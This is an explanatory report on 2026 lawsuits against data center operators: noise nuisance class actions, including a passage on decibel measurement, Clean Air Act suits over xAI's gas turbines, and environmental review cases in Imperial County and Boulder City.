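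Mims's reasons were that complaints about noise, light, trucks and exhaust are easy to plead, sway judges and juries, and are hard to disprove because people differ so much in what bothers them. The third reason is a little overstated, since courts ask how the noise would affect an ordinary person and disregard unusual sensitivity, but an operator still can't easily prove that a neighbor's sleep was undisturbed.

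The alert advised developers to measure noise, dust and traffic before building, so that they can later show how much the data center added. It also advised them to treat the zoning hearing as a source of evidence for a future trial. A graphic that helps win a vote could later hurt the developer in court, and a promise to neighbors could create a legal "duty". Residents, however, increasingly want promises they can enforce.

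Statements made at a planning hearing can later be used in a lawsuit. In Vineland, New Jersey, residents who say data center noise shakes their beds sued in December 2026. Their complaint quotes someone as telling the city's planning board in 2024 that "data centers almost have no noise to them at all", according to TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026) likewise warns that plaintiffs search permitting records for gaps between promised and actual effects. The safest way to avoid such a gap is to predict the effects accurately, which requires a proper sound study before the hearing.

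### What a neighbor has to prove

Private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a neighbor's use and enjoyment of land. State courts developed the rules case by case, and many courts draw on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute.

The plaintiff first needs a legal interest in the affected property, which owners and tenants have but people who only work or jog nearby do not. This is why the proposed class actions cover both owner-occupants and renters. Most of the complaints add a claim for public nuisance, an interference with a right that the whole community shares. A private plaintiff can usually bring that claim only by showing a different kind of harm from everyone else's, which is hard to do while also arguing that thousands of people suffer in the same way.

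The harm must also be substantial. In their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Garret Ostergaard and David and Joy Wade describe noise from Microsoft's data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Ostergaard says the constant noise made it so hard to sleep that he moved from a third shift to a second. The Wades say they hear a distracting hum in the evenings while on the patio they built. A court would probably take lost sleep more seriously than a spoiled evening outdoors, though both can count.

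Unreasonableness is usually the hardest part of a nuisance claim to prove. Under the *Restatement*'s main test, an interference is unreasonable if the harm outweighs the usefulness of the activity. An operator can argue that its data center is useful by pointing to the hospitals, banks and businesses that depend on its computers. Some states also accept a second *Restatement* test, which helps plaintiffs who live near a profitable data center. Under that test, a company may have to pay for serious harm, however useful its work is, if it could afford to compensate its neighbors without closing.

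In many states the plaintiff also has to show that the operator was at fault. The Texas Supreme Court held in a 2016 case about a noisy gas compressor station that the defendant must have created the nuisance intentionally, negligently or through an abnormally dangerous activity. A company can act "intentionally" if it knows the noise is reaching people's homes and carries on, even if it doesn't want to annoy anybody. Complaints and official notices are therefore valuable evidence of what the company knew.

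The moratorium that prompted the alert was adopted in Louisiana, which does not use common-law nuisance. Under the state's Civil Code, neighbors can generally recover damages only if the owner knew or should have known that its works would cause harm and could have prevented it with reasonable care.

The plaintiff must then trace the noise to the defendant. Microsoft made this easier in Mount Pleasant by identifying its own cooling fans as the source of the hum. The Vineland residents are also suing Microsoft, although it neither owns nor runs the site. Microsoft is paying the Dutch cloud provider Nebius more than $17 billion for computing power, and Nebius uses the campus, which DataOne owns. The plaintiffs will have to explain why Microsoft, as a customer, is responsible for its supplier's generators.

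A successful plaintiff can receive money for lost enjoyment and lower property value, an injunction, or both. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court found that a cement plant was a nuisance but let it keep operating if its owner paid the neighbors for their permanent losses. The court did so because those losses came to $185,000, while the plant had cost more than $45 million. The owner of a data center worth billions would have a strong argument for the same treatment. But a judge could still order quieter fans or limit when generators run, and either might cost the owner more than the damages.

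### Permits, earlier arrivals and deadlines

A permit or zoning approval helps a defendant but rarely ends the case. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Court* (2026) suggests using compliance with permits, zoning conditions and noise standards as evidence that the operation is reasonable. A California statute provides that nothing done under the express authority of a statute is a nuisance, but courts there read it narrowly, so an ordinary local approval is unlikely to qualify for this defense.

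*The Hum Next Door*, Boring's article for a property brokerage, goes further and says that compliance with a local decibel limit "isn't proving to be a defense". That is premature, since the article names no data center case in which a court decided the point. The article is right that a neighbor generally doesn't need to prove a violation for a nuisance claim. If there was one, the neighbor may be able to add a claim for negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as negligence.

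An operator may also argue that the plaintiff "came to the nuisance" by moving in after the noise began. Most courts treat this as one factor, not a complete defense. The argument could matter more as people buy homes near existing campuses, but it doesn't help against someone who lived there before the campus. In Dowagiac, Michigan, some residents have lived near the site for almost a century, according to Tom's Hardware's *It sounds like someone set up a vacuum*. The operator could still argue that these residents never lived in a purely residential area, because the building across the street was industrial for decades.

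Filing deadlines vary by state. Michigan generally gives neighbors three years to sue, and its Court of Appeals held in 2009 that a continuing nuisance does not restart that period. Courts in some other states let neighbors sue over the recent part of a long-running nuisance. According to the Dowagiac complaint, the data center began operating in March 2022, more than four years before the suit. But residents told WXYZ that the round-the-clock noise began in 2024 (*Neighbors say noise from Michigan data center is 24/7*). Much of their case could depend on which date the court uses.

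### How to measure a hum

Decibels are logarithmic, so they do not add like ordinary numbers. If ten identical cooling units each produce 60 decibels at a house, together they produce ten times the sound energy of one unit, which is 60 + 10 × log₁₀(10), or 70 decibels. Most people hear an increase of 10 decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness. Switching off five of the units would lower the level by only about 3 decibels. To get back to 60, the operator would have to switch off nine units or make each unit 10 decibels quieter.

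Noise fades with distance more slowly than people expect. Each doubling of the distance from a small source reduces the level by about 6 decibels, so 70 decibels at 300 feet becomes 64 at 600 feet, 58 at 1,200 and 52 at 2,400. Near a long row of equipment, the reduction is closer to 3 decibels per doubling. Wind or a cool, still night can carry sound farther than these estimates. Air absorbs high pitches better than low ones, so a distant neighbor may hear mostly the hum.

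Most local noise limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which roughly copy the ear's response to quiet sounds and heavily discount low pitches. C-weighted decibels (dBC) discount low pitches much less. A 70-decibel hum at 63 hertz, a low pitch that a large fan might produce, measures about 44 dBA but 69 dBC. It would meet a nighttime limit of 50 dBA, but a person in a quiet bedroom could still hear it clearly. Boring reports that Prince William County, Virginia, is moving to C-weighted limits and to octave-band limits, which set a separate maximum for each range of pitches.

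The Mount Pleasant plaintiffs rely on this difference, but they overstate it. Their complaint describes the hum as "infrasound" that decibel meters can't reliably detect. Infrasound is below about 20 hertz, and people generally can't hear it, so a hum audible from a patio must be at least partly above that frequency. A good meter can record low-frequency sound if the user chooses the right setting. The problem is that a local ordinance may count only the A-weighted reading.

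Without a noise study from before construction, neither side can separate the data center's noise from the background. If a meter at a house reads 50 decibels with the data center running, the operator may want to blame the highway. But if an earlier study had measured 47 decibels at the same place, hour and season, the data center would be contributing about 47 decibels too, because two equal sounds together measure about 3 decibels more than either alone. The study could also hurt the developer. If it had measured 35 decibels at night, the same reading of 50 would be strong evidence that the data center made the neighborhood louder.

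A useful noise baseline covers several weeks, includes nights and weekends, and records low frequencies as well as dBA. The developer should measure at the property line, where many ordinances apply, and, with permission, at the nearest homes, where a nuisance would occur. A reading next to the equipment is a poor guide to the noise at either place. Duquesne University's *When the Hum Never Stops* cites figures showing that cooling towers can reach 85 dBA and rooftop air-handling units 85 to 100 dBA, but the noise level in a bedroom depends on walls, distance and the number of units.

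Crowell & Moring's *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026) advises operators to audit their noise before a plaintiff's expert does, and to document what they do to reduce it. This is good advice only for a company prepared to act on the results, because if an audit found a problem and the company did nothing for months, the audit would help neighbors prove that the company knew.

### The main lawsuits

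Four disputes show the range of evidence. The dates in the table are from 2026.

| Place and defendant | Filed | People the suit would cover | Evidence about the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowagiac, Mich.: Alliance Cloud Services | May 26 | Households within one mile | City fined the operator, which disputes the readings |
| Southaven, Miss.: xAI and related companies | June 8 | More than 10,000 residents | Residents' readings of up to 70 dBA |
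| Mount Pleasant, Wis.: Microsoft | July 1 | Households within 1.5 miles | Complaints from neighbors; no site readings in the complaint |
| Vineland, N.J.: DataOne, Nebius and Microsoft | December 2 | Possibly more than 10,000 people within about three miles | Accounts of noise and vibration indoors |

The Southaven plant uses gas turbines to power xAI's data centers in neighboring Memphis. According to Crowell & Moring's summary of the complaint, the number of turbines grew from three to 57 in less than a year. Residents describe squealing, roaring and a low rumble, and they allege lost sleep, tinnitus and lower property values. They want compensation, punitive damages and an order to reduce the noise. Mississippi Free Press' *Southaven Residents Sue xAI Alleging Near Constant Noise From Gas Turbines* reported that the three plaintiffs all help run the Safe and Sound Coalition, a local group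 that opposes xAI's activities in Southaven.

xAI has spent more than $20 million on a wall, an earthen barrier and trees. People more than a mile away still complain, according to Fearn (2026), in *Data Center Noise Is Keeping Neighbors Up*. Both facts may be true, because low-frequency sound bends over barriers and passes through foliage more easily than high-pitched sound does. The spending supports the company's claim that it tried to help, but a court would also ask why it installed dozens of turbines before it had controlled the noise.

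Eggers (2026), in *Residents file lawsuit challenging noise pollution from Elon Musk's data center*, reported another suit in September over the same turbines. On September 23, residents of south Memphis filed a class action in Tennessee that also alleges dust and ash on their properties, according to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing them (*Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation*). TechSpot reported that the company has offered to buy hundreds of nearby homes on condition that the owners don't sue.

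Microsoft appears to have a better defense in Mount Pleasant, judging by its own account. In April, it said in *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026) that cooling fans running at high speed during startup had caused the hum. It said the site met the local noise ordinance but admitted that it had not expected the tone to travel so far. On June 18, it wrote that changes to the fans had "fully resolved the issue", citing its own independent monitoring and several neighbors.

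Ostergaard and the Wades sued 13 days later and said the noise was continuing. On July 20, Microsoft said it was still working on short-term measures. It also said it was committed to "evaluation" of additional sound reduction components, which it had promised in April and June to install. The plaintiffs' lawyers will be interested in that change and in any discrepancy between the word "fully" and the later work. Microsoft could settle much of the dispute by publishing its sound readings, including those at low frequencies.

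Residents of Dowagiac live near a 30-megawatt data center that also mines Bitcoin. In March, the city adopted its first industrial noise ordinance, which set limits of 65 decibels by day and 55 at night. It then fined the operator's parent company, Hyperscale Data, which disputes the noise readings and the measurement method. The company plans to expand the site to 340 megawatts, according to *Michigan Data Center Faces Class Action Lawsuit* (2026), and has offered to buy some residents' homes. The expansion makes an early ruling more valuable to both sides because installing quieter equipment from the start costs less than adding it later.

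Vineland has had three noise suits. In the first, filed on May 26, two neighbors sued DataOne after a county health inspection led to a notice of violation. The judge questioned whether the case belonged in federal court, because the plaintiffs had not properly stated the company's citizenship. They withdrew the suit on June 19, before the judge had considered the noise.

The December plaintiffs say DataOne had 16 gas generators running by October 2025 and 62 by June 2026. State regulators fined the company more than $1 million in September for running them without permits. DataOne says the generators are temporary and has asked to run 58 of them full-time until quieter fuel cells arrive. One plaintiff, Jason Hernandez, tried soundproofing his five-year-old daughter's bedroom and says she still can't sleep. Lieff Cabraser (2026), which represents the residents along with Weitz & Luxenberg,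 says its clients are also suing for negligence, trespass and violations of local noise ordinances. They want damages, and they want operations halted unless the companies can run the site without harming the neighborhood.

Cryptocurrency mines are a useful comparison because they also run rows of computers and fans day and night. Residents have sued one in North Tonawanda, New York, and another in Hood County, Texas, where the litigation began in October 2024. In the most informative decision so far, a Texas court refused to dismiss residents' nuisance claims against a mine and let them proceed to discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The ruling means only that the residents described a valid claim, which they would still have to prove. WilmerHale also mentions an earlier dispute in Tennessee that ended in a negotiated shutdown.

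### The case for each side

The residents' best argument is that the operator should pay for a side effect it could have prevented. Many of them lived there first. The noise continues at night, and they can escape it only by moving, perhaps at a loss. The operator chose the site, the equipment and the opening date, and it earns the revenue. It can also buy quieter fans or enclose its generators, while residents can do little beyond closing their windows. Emma Dietz, a lawyer for residents in several of the cases, told Fearn that construction can outpace regulation and that lawsuits fill the gap. That happened in Vineland, where dozens of generators were running before the state fined anyone.

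Operators can answer that they need to know the rules before they build. An engineer can design for 50 dBA at a property line, but not for whatever a jury later finds unreasonable. If a town's limit doesn't capture low-frequency sound, it may be fairer to change the limit for everyone and give existing sites time to comply. Operators can also say that some early noise comes from startup and that they have already fixed it.

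The evidence in some complaints is thin. The New Jersey, Michigan and Wisconsin suits all allege that data center noise can exceed 48 to 60 dBA in the community. The Wisconsin complaint takes that range from a general paper on data centers and health, not from measurements at Microsoft's site. The same Detroit firm, Liddle Sheets, worked on the Michigan and Wisconsin cases, and one passage in the Wisconsin complaint mistakenly calls the data center "the Landfill". Crowell & Moring, which defends companies, describes the similar complaints as a coordinated campaign by law firms that recruit clients. Crowell may be right, but the neighbors could still be hearing the noise they describe even if their lawyers reused a template.

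Evidence on property values is also mixed. Boring notes that studies of whole ZIP codes have found small effects that are not clearly negative, though such studies could miss a loss on the few streets closest to a site. A plaintiff would need to compare sales of similar homes at different distances from the site, before and after the noise began.

On the reported facts, the residents' case is stronger in Southaven and Vineland than in Mount Pleasant. The Southaven residents have readings. In Vineland, the state has penalized the operator for running generators without permits, but those permits concern air pollution, so the penalty doesn't prove that the noise was excessive. The Mount Pleasant case depends on whether the hum continued after June, which is unclear from the public statements.

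### Whether the predicted wave has come

Residents filed at least ten noise suits over data centers and cryptocurrency mines in 2026, in at least eight communities. *Markley Lowell Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over ‘Noise Pollution’* (2026) describes one of them, in Lowell, Massachusetts. Mims was right about the kind of lawsuit and the timing, since the filings began within about three months of the alert. The suits are still few compared with the more than 3,000 data centers operating in the United States, but the Pew Research Center, cited by Fearn, estimates that 42% of adults live within five miles of an existing or planned data center.

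TechRadar's *6 data centers hit by lawsuits* (2026) reported in September that none of the noise cases had gone to trial or reached summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial. The offers to buy homes suggest that operators near Memphis and in Dowagiac see a financial risk, but such offers are also a cheap way to make room for an expansion.

The decisions on class certification may matter most. A judge can let a few residents represent thousands only if the issues they share outweigh their differences. Operators have a good argument that residents' exposure to noise differs too much with distance. By the 6-decibel rule, a house 1.5 miles from a data center receives about 16 decibels less than one a quarter of a mile away, even before accounting for hills and buildings. The residents could respond by proposing a smaller class, dividing it by distance, or asking the court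 to decide only the common questions together.

The Wisconsin plaintiffs say that more than $5 million is at stake and that over a thousand households live in the area. Split among a thousand households, $5 million would be $5,000 each. Few families could afford acoustic experts and years of litigation on their own to recover that amount, so most of the neighbors would probably never sue unless a court certified a class.

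## Preparing for air, water and environmental review cases

A developer with all its local approvals can still lose its air permit, pay fines for running equipment without one, or have to start again because officials skipped an environmental study. These cases depend less than nuisance suits on how much a neighbor suffers. The main question is usually whether the developer or the government followed a required procedure, which a judge can often answer from documents. In the alert that predicted nuisance claims, Mims also warned of Clean Air Act suits and said backup power was the likely cause.

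### Who can bring a case, and what they can win

The table covers the main routes. Deadlines for permit appeals vary by state, so the first row is only a guide.

| Route | Who can use it | Notice or deadline | What a challenger can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit appeal | People affected by the permit, who may need to have commented on the draft | Often about 30 days after the decision | A canceled, changed or reconsidered permit |
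| Citizen suit under the Clean Air Act | Anyone the pollution harms, or a group with such a member | Usually 60 days' notice before suing; five years to seek penalties | An order to comply, penalties and legal fees |
| Challenge under California's review law | People with a stake in the project who raised their objections in time | 30 days after a notice of approval, 35 after a notice of exemption, 180 if there was no notice | Cancellation of the approval until the review is done |
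| Appeal over federal land | People affected by a Bureau of Land Management decision | Generally 30 days | Suspension or reversal of the decision |

In a citizen suit, private parties enforce an environmental statute. They must first give 60 days' notice, so that the company has time to comply and the government has time to bring its own case. If the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation in court, citizens cannot start a separate suit, though they may join the existing one. Any penalties go to the US Treasury, so residents who want compensation have to sue on a claim such as nuisance.

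A group such as the NAACP, the civil rights organization, can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them has been harmed. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the company's turbines. She wears earplugs to sleep and worries about her lungs when she waters her plants.

Environmental review laws make the government study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to federal agencies, and the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) applies to state and local ones. Neither law fines developers or bans harmful projects, which officials may still approve after a proper study.

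Federal environmental review cases became harder for challengers to win in 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* to give agencies substantial deference on what to study. California's law is more favorable to challengers. An agency must prepare a full environmental impact report if substantial evidence supports a "fair argument" that a project may significantly harm the environment.

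Michigan has no comparable review law for local approvals, but its Environmental Protection Act lets any person ask a court to stop conduct likely to pollute or impair the state's air, water or other natural resources. Developers there still need to prepare for environmental lawsuits.

### When backup generators become a major source

Most data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts. The engines emit nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. One generator matters little to an air regulator, but a hyperscale campus can have dozens, and the regulator counts their combined emissions.

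The calculation uses potential to emit, the most pollution the equipment could release in a year at full capacity, unless an enforceable limit keeps it lower. For most equipment, that means assuming it runs all 8,760 hours of the year. Emergency generators aren't expected to run that much, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has advised regulators since 1995 to assume 500 hours by default.

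In an area that meets federal air standards, most facilities become a major source at 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The developer must then get a permit before construction, model the effect on local air, and install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment on the draft permit. The threshold for a federal operating permit is 100 tons a year. In areas with bad smog, the construction permit threshold for nitrogen oxides falls to between 10 and 100 tons a year, depending on the severity.

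A campus with forty 2.5-megawatt diesel generators would have 100,000 kilowatts of generating capacity. At 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, the generators would emit 640 kilograms an hour at full output, or about 0.7 US tons.

| Hours each generator runs in a year | Nitrogen oxides | Result in an area with clean air |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 70 tons | Below both thresholds |
| 142 | About 100 tons | Needs a federal operating permit |
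| 354 | About 250 tons | Major source; needs a construction permit with full controls |
| 500 | About 350 tons | Well above the major-source threshold |

The 6.4-gram figure is the federal limit for new emergency diesel generators of this size. It covers nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons together, so it slightly overstates the nitrogen oxides from an engine that barely complies. It is also an average over a test cycle, so an engine can emit more at some loads. Generators that meet the stricter limit for nonemergency use, 0.67 grams, would emit about 37 tons in 500 hours.

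The developer can stay below a threshold by accepting a permit condition that caps the engines' hours or fuel use. Federal rules already limit emergency engines to 100 hours a year of testing and maintenance, but they set no limit on hours in a real emergency, so they don't cap the engines' potential to emit. The permit has to cap total hours or fuel use, and the operator needs hour meters and fuel records to prove compliance.

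A very low cap can cause trouble later, because a single ice storm could use up 100 hours, or just over four days. Mims noted that federal emergency orders after severe winter weather had already drawn attention to data centers' backup systems. In a clean-air area, a cap of 300 hours would keep this campus at about 210 tons and allow more than 12 days of running time, though the operator would need a federal operating permit.

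### The federal rule for temporary gas turbines

Some developers who can't wait for a grid connection generate their own power with gas turbines, often mounted on trailers. These turbines may run day and night, so the 500-hour assumption doesn't apply.

Companies have argued that turbines on trailers are mobile equipment. Federal rules exempt some portable engines from permits for stationary sources if they stay in one place for less than 12 months. But the exemption excludes engines that are subject to EPA performance standards for stationary sources, and those standards cover all but the smallest gas turbines. Under the standards, a turbine that doesn't propel itself while working is stationary, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability".

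In January 2026, the EPA revised its turbine standards to give turbines that stay at one site for up to 24 months lighter requirements than permanent ones, but it still treated them as stationary. Mims told clients that the EPA's position meant temporary turbines at data centers need air permits. A developer should therefore calculate potential to emit before renting any turbines, even briefly.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

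xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus data center in Memphis and powered it partly with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center says the company ran at least 35 there without permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The company later got permits for 15, as Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, reported from a CNBC documentary.

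Colossus 2, also in Memphis, gets power from the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that led to the noise suits. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would be exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. xAI began running 18 turbines there that summer, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and had 69 by the end of July 2026.

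The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sent notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later. Their complaint covers the 27 turbines that xAI had installed by December 2025, which could generate at least 495 megawatts. They allege that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the major-source threshold. At that average rate per turbine, four would be enough to reach the threshold. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's legal teams, reports that the turbines could also emit up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, and that the nearest homes are half a mile away.

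These are estimates of potential emissions. Actual emissions may have been lower if the turbines ran for fewer hours or at lower loads. But unless xAI accepted an enforceable limit, the 27 turbines would fall under 250 tons only if the plaintiffs' estimate were far too high.

The plaintiffs want the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year could cost up to $45.4 million. That may not be much for a company building several giant data centers, so an order to switch off the turbines would be the greater threat. In May, the plaintiffs asked for such an order while the case continued. Their lawyers said in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that xAI had installed six more turbines after receiving the notice.

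xAI's main defense is that the turbines are temporary and mobile, and that it relied on what the state had told it. The plaintiffs reply that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an article by a law firm. xAI also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law.

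The federal government sided with xAI. On June 15, the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. It cited national security, with support from a Pentagon official. If the government had the power to end such cases, it could protect any company from a citizen suit. Another firm, Beveridge & Diamond, warned in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* that the same logic could extend to other environmental statutes.

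Judge Debra Brown rejected both attempts to dismiss the case. On October 19 she let the government join the case but not dismiss it, and an appeals court refused to suspend the proceedings (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On October 30 she denied xAI's own motion. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but ruled that the state's view did not bind the court and that the turbines are not mobile sources (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

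Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the second ruling removes its most important defense. Mississippi's air rules became federally enforceable when the EPA approved them, so a state official can't waive them with a letter. xAI's reliance on the state is more likely to reduce any penalty than to excuse a violation, because judges consider good faith when they set the amount. Neither ruling ordered xAI to stop the turbines.

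The company has meanwhile moved toward a permitted plant. In July it agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*), which it expects to take about a year. After a hearing on November 9 and 10, the state's permit board upheld its earlier permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The permit covers the new plant and doesn't excuse any past violations by the temporary one.

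### Imperial County: one project split into several permits

The developer that defeated Imperial County's emergency moratorium in September lost a more important case the same month. Its 330-megawatt data center would stand next to the Victoria Ranch neighborhood and include a substation, batteries, gas generators and a water treatment plant.

CEQA applies only when officials have discretion. A ministerial permit, which they must issue if the plans meet fixed standards, needs no environmental review. In California, a by-right use can therefore spare a developer both a political vote and a long study, but only if every approval is ministerial. Sebastian Rucci, the lawyer behind the project, had argued that he designed it to be exempt from CEQA review.

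Imperial County treated the permits separately. It issued a notice of exemption for the grading permit, and in April 2026 its Board of Supervisors approved a lot merger, which combined parcels into one site. The City of Imperial and the Sierra Club sued. On September 9, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the approval and ordered a full environmental impact report (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*).

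Anderholt reasoned that the county should have identified the whole project before classifying its permits. He wrote that agencies may not "divide one integrated development into smaller pieces" to avoid review (quoted by Bot Mutiny from Courthouse News). The record supported a fair argument that the complete data center could cause significant harm, even if merging a few lots would not.

Rucci said he would seek a new trial and then appeal. He told Courthouse News that the people demanding a review had refused to discuss ways to reduce the project's effects, which suggested to him that they wanted to stop it rather than improve it. He may be right about some of them, but a challenger's motive for wanting the study is legally irrelevant. Under the ruling, the county can still approve the data center once the study is done.

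### The same developer's suit over river water

Residents can also bring citizen suits under the Clean Water Act, for example over muddy runoff from a construction site or cooling water discharged without a permit. They generally have to give 60 days' notice and show that the violation is continuing. The water dispute in Imperial County, by contrast, is about supply, and the developer is the plaintiff.

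From December 2025, Rucci's company promised that its data center would use recycled wastewater from nearby cities. In February its lawyer's website said the project "does not touch a single drop of the Colorado River". The Imperial Irrigation District rejected the company's application in May, and by June the company had sued the district for 260 million gallons of river water a year. The company called the river a "last resort" and said the cities of Imperial and El Centro had backed out of talks about recycled water.

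The data center would use about 750,000 gallons of water a day, or 274 million a year, so the requested supply would cover about 95% of its needs. That is as much as 7,300 county residents use, but less than 0.03% of the district's yearly entitlement of 3.1 million acre-feet, most of which goes to farms. The volume requested is modest for this district, although the river is badly overused.

The change of plan hurts the company more than the volume of water does. Residents who doubted the promise now have evidence that it was premature, and the court-ordered review will have to address the uncertainty about supply. California's Supreme Court held in 2007 that an environmental impact report must identify a large project's likely water sources and consider the effects of using them. Until the company has a contract or wins its lawsuit, the report may have to examine the river and the recycled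 supply as alternatives.

### Boulder City: a solar farm's study for a data center

The Bureau of Land Management relied on an old study to approve a data center near Boulder City, Nevada, the first on the public land it manages. Townsite Solar 2 had received approval in 2023 for solar panels and batteries on the site, but in 2025 it asked to build a data center there instead. The Bureau did no new environmental analysis because it considered the data center "essentially like" the solar plant, with similar effects.

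Boulder City appealed, as did a group of opponents that included the Center for Biological Diversity. On September 1, 2026, the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a tribunal within the Bureau's parent department, suspended the authorization. *Federal judge halts data center construction on Nevada public land* (Solis, 2026) reports that the board concluded the Bureau had probably violated NEPA because the two projects were not substantially the same. The board also found that construction would probably cause permanent harm, which outweighed the developer's temporary financial loss.

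The board has not made a final decision on the appeals. It expedited them and told the Bureau to respond by September 21, but the project was still in dispute on December 2, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026). The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling may help the Bureau if the case reaches a court, although courts are more likely to defer to an agency that studied the proposed project in little detail than to one that studied a different project.

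### How the delays compare with a moratorium

Most local moratoria have a fixed end date, but environmental cases do not.

| Case | What happened to the project | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial County | Court overturned the April approval after five months | Must complete a full review, unless the developer wins a new trial or an appeal |
| Boulder City | Board suspended the authorization before construction | Stopped for three months, with no end date |
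| Southaven | Turbines kept running during the lawsuit | No court-ordered stop; penalties possible |

The Imperial ruling could easily delay the developer longer than the moratorium would have. California law generally gives a county a year to finish an environmental impact report after it accepts an application as complete, and large projects often take longer. If a new review began in October 2026 and took a year, the developer would not be back where it was in April 2026 until October 2027, about 18 months later. Opponents could then challenge the new report.

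In Southaven, by contrast, the lawsuit had not visibly slowed the company down nearly ten months after the NAACP's notice. Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Musk announced two more data centers for the site in the same week that Brown refused to dismiss the suit. A citizen suit often begins when the equipment is already running, so the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge to order it shut off, whereas a review case suspends a permission that the developer needs before it can build.

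### Precautions that would have changed the results

In Southaven, xAI could have applied for a construction permit before installing the turbines. That would have removed the basis of the NAACP's suit, but it would probably have delayed the turbines by many months, because the Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application. xAI avoided that delay by relying on the state's exemption. Whether the choice was worthwhile depends on the penalties and on any order to stop. The approach is unsuitable for a smaller company that relies on a loan, because the loan agreement is likely to require all permits before the lender releases money.

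Developers should also ask the EPA for its view when a state offers an exemption, so that they learn of any disagreement before leasing turbines. Fewer turbines, better controls or an enforceable cap on emissions might keep a temporary plant below the major-source threshold, though that would be hard at 495 megawatts.

In Imperial County, the developer could have volunteered for a full review as soon as it knew the project needed even one discretionary approval. A report begun in December 2025, when the developer was already making promises about water, might have been nearly finished a year later. The developer should also have signed contracts for recycled water before advertising that it would use it.

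The Boulder City mistake would probably have been the cheapest to avoid. Townsite asked for the change in 2025, and federal law sets a one-year deadline for an environmental assessment, the shorter of the two main kinds of NEPA study. A developer can insist on a study of the project it plans to build and pay for the technical work, although the government must write the decision itself.

A complete file would not have satisfied every opponent. Opponents can challenge even a thorough report, and the neighbors of Victoria Ranch would still have had a data center beside their homes. After losing, Rucci said he was looking at other sites with no homes nearby.

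## Earning public trust as well as permits

Monica Sanders, a law professor who studies climate resilience, argues in *Data Centers Need More Than Permits, They Need Public Trust* that even if a permit may be enough to start construction, a community needs trust to live with the result. She cites the estimated $64 billion in blocked and delayed projects as the cost of distrust, though her argument would hold at a much lower figure.

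Sanders first discusses unequal access to information. Many residents learn of a project from a hearing notice, then receive many technical documents and have little time to comment. Their local government may not be much better prepared. Buddy Rizer, who runs economic development in Loudoun County, Virginia, says in Data Center Frontier's *The Next Data Center Constraint* that some communities facing their first large proposal have one economic development official and an administrative assistant.

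She also thinks officials oversell the benefits, because a data center creates fewer jobs than people expect from such a large building. She criticizes enforcement most sharply, because companies often monitor themselves and agreements may define benefits loosely. Residents who suspect that nobody can enforce a promise will assume the company won't keep it.

She proposes a remedy for each problem. Developers should disclose power demand, water use, emissions and noise in plain terms, including what would happen in extreme heat or an outage lasting several days. Their promises should have numbers and dates that an auditor can check. Residents and local governments should have help from funded, independent experts. Paid training for local people should start before construction.

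The training proposal is the hardest to justify, given how few jobs data centers create. Two campuses planned in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, would employ about 300 people in roughly 2 million square feet. Graduates of a program limited to data center work would soon run out of vacancies, so it would make more sense to train electricians and cooling technicians who can also work elsewhere in the region.

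### What developers and residents answer

In *I'm a data center CEO. Communities deserve better partners, not blanket bans* (Crosby, 2026), Chris Crosby, the chief executive of Compass Datacenters, admits that the industry has earned some of the skepticism it faces and invites communities to demand more on water, energy and accountability. But he objects to blanket moratoria because "they prevent the conversations needed to earn" trust.

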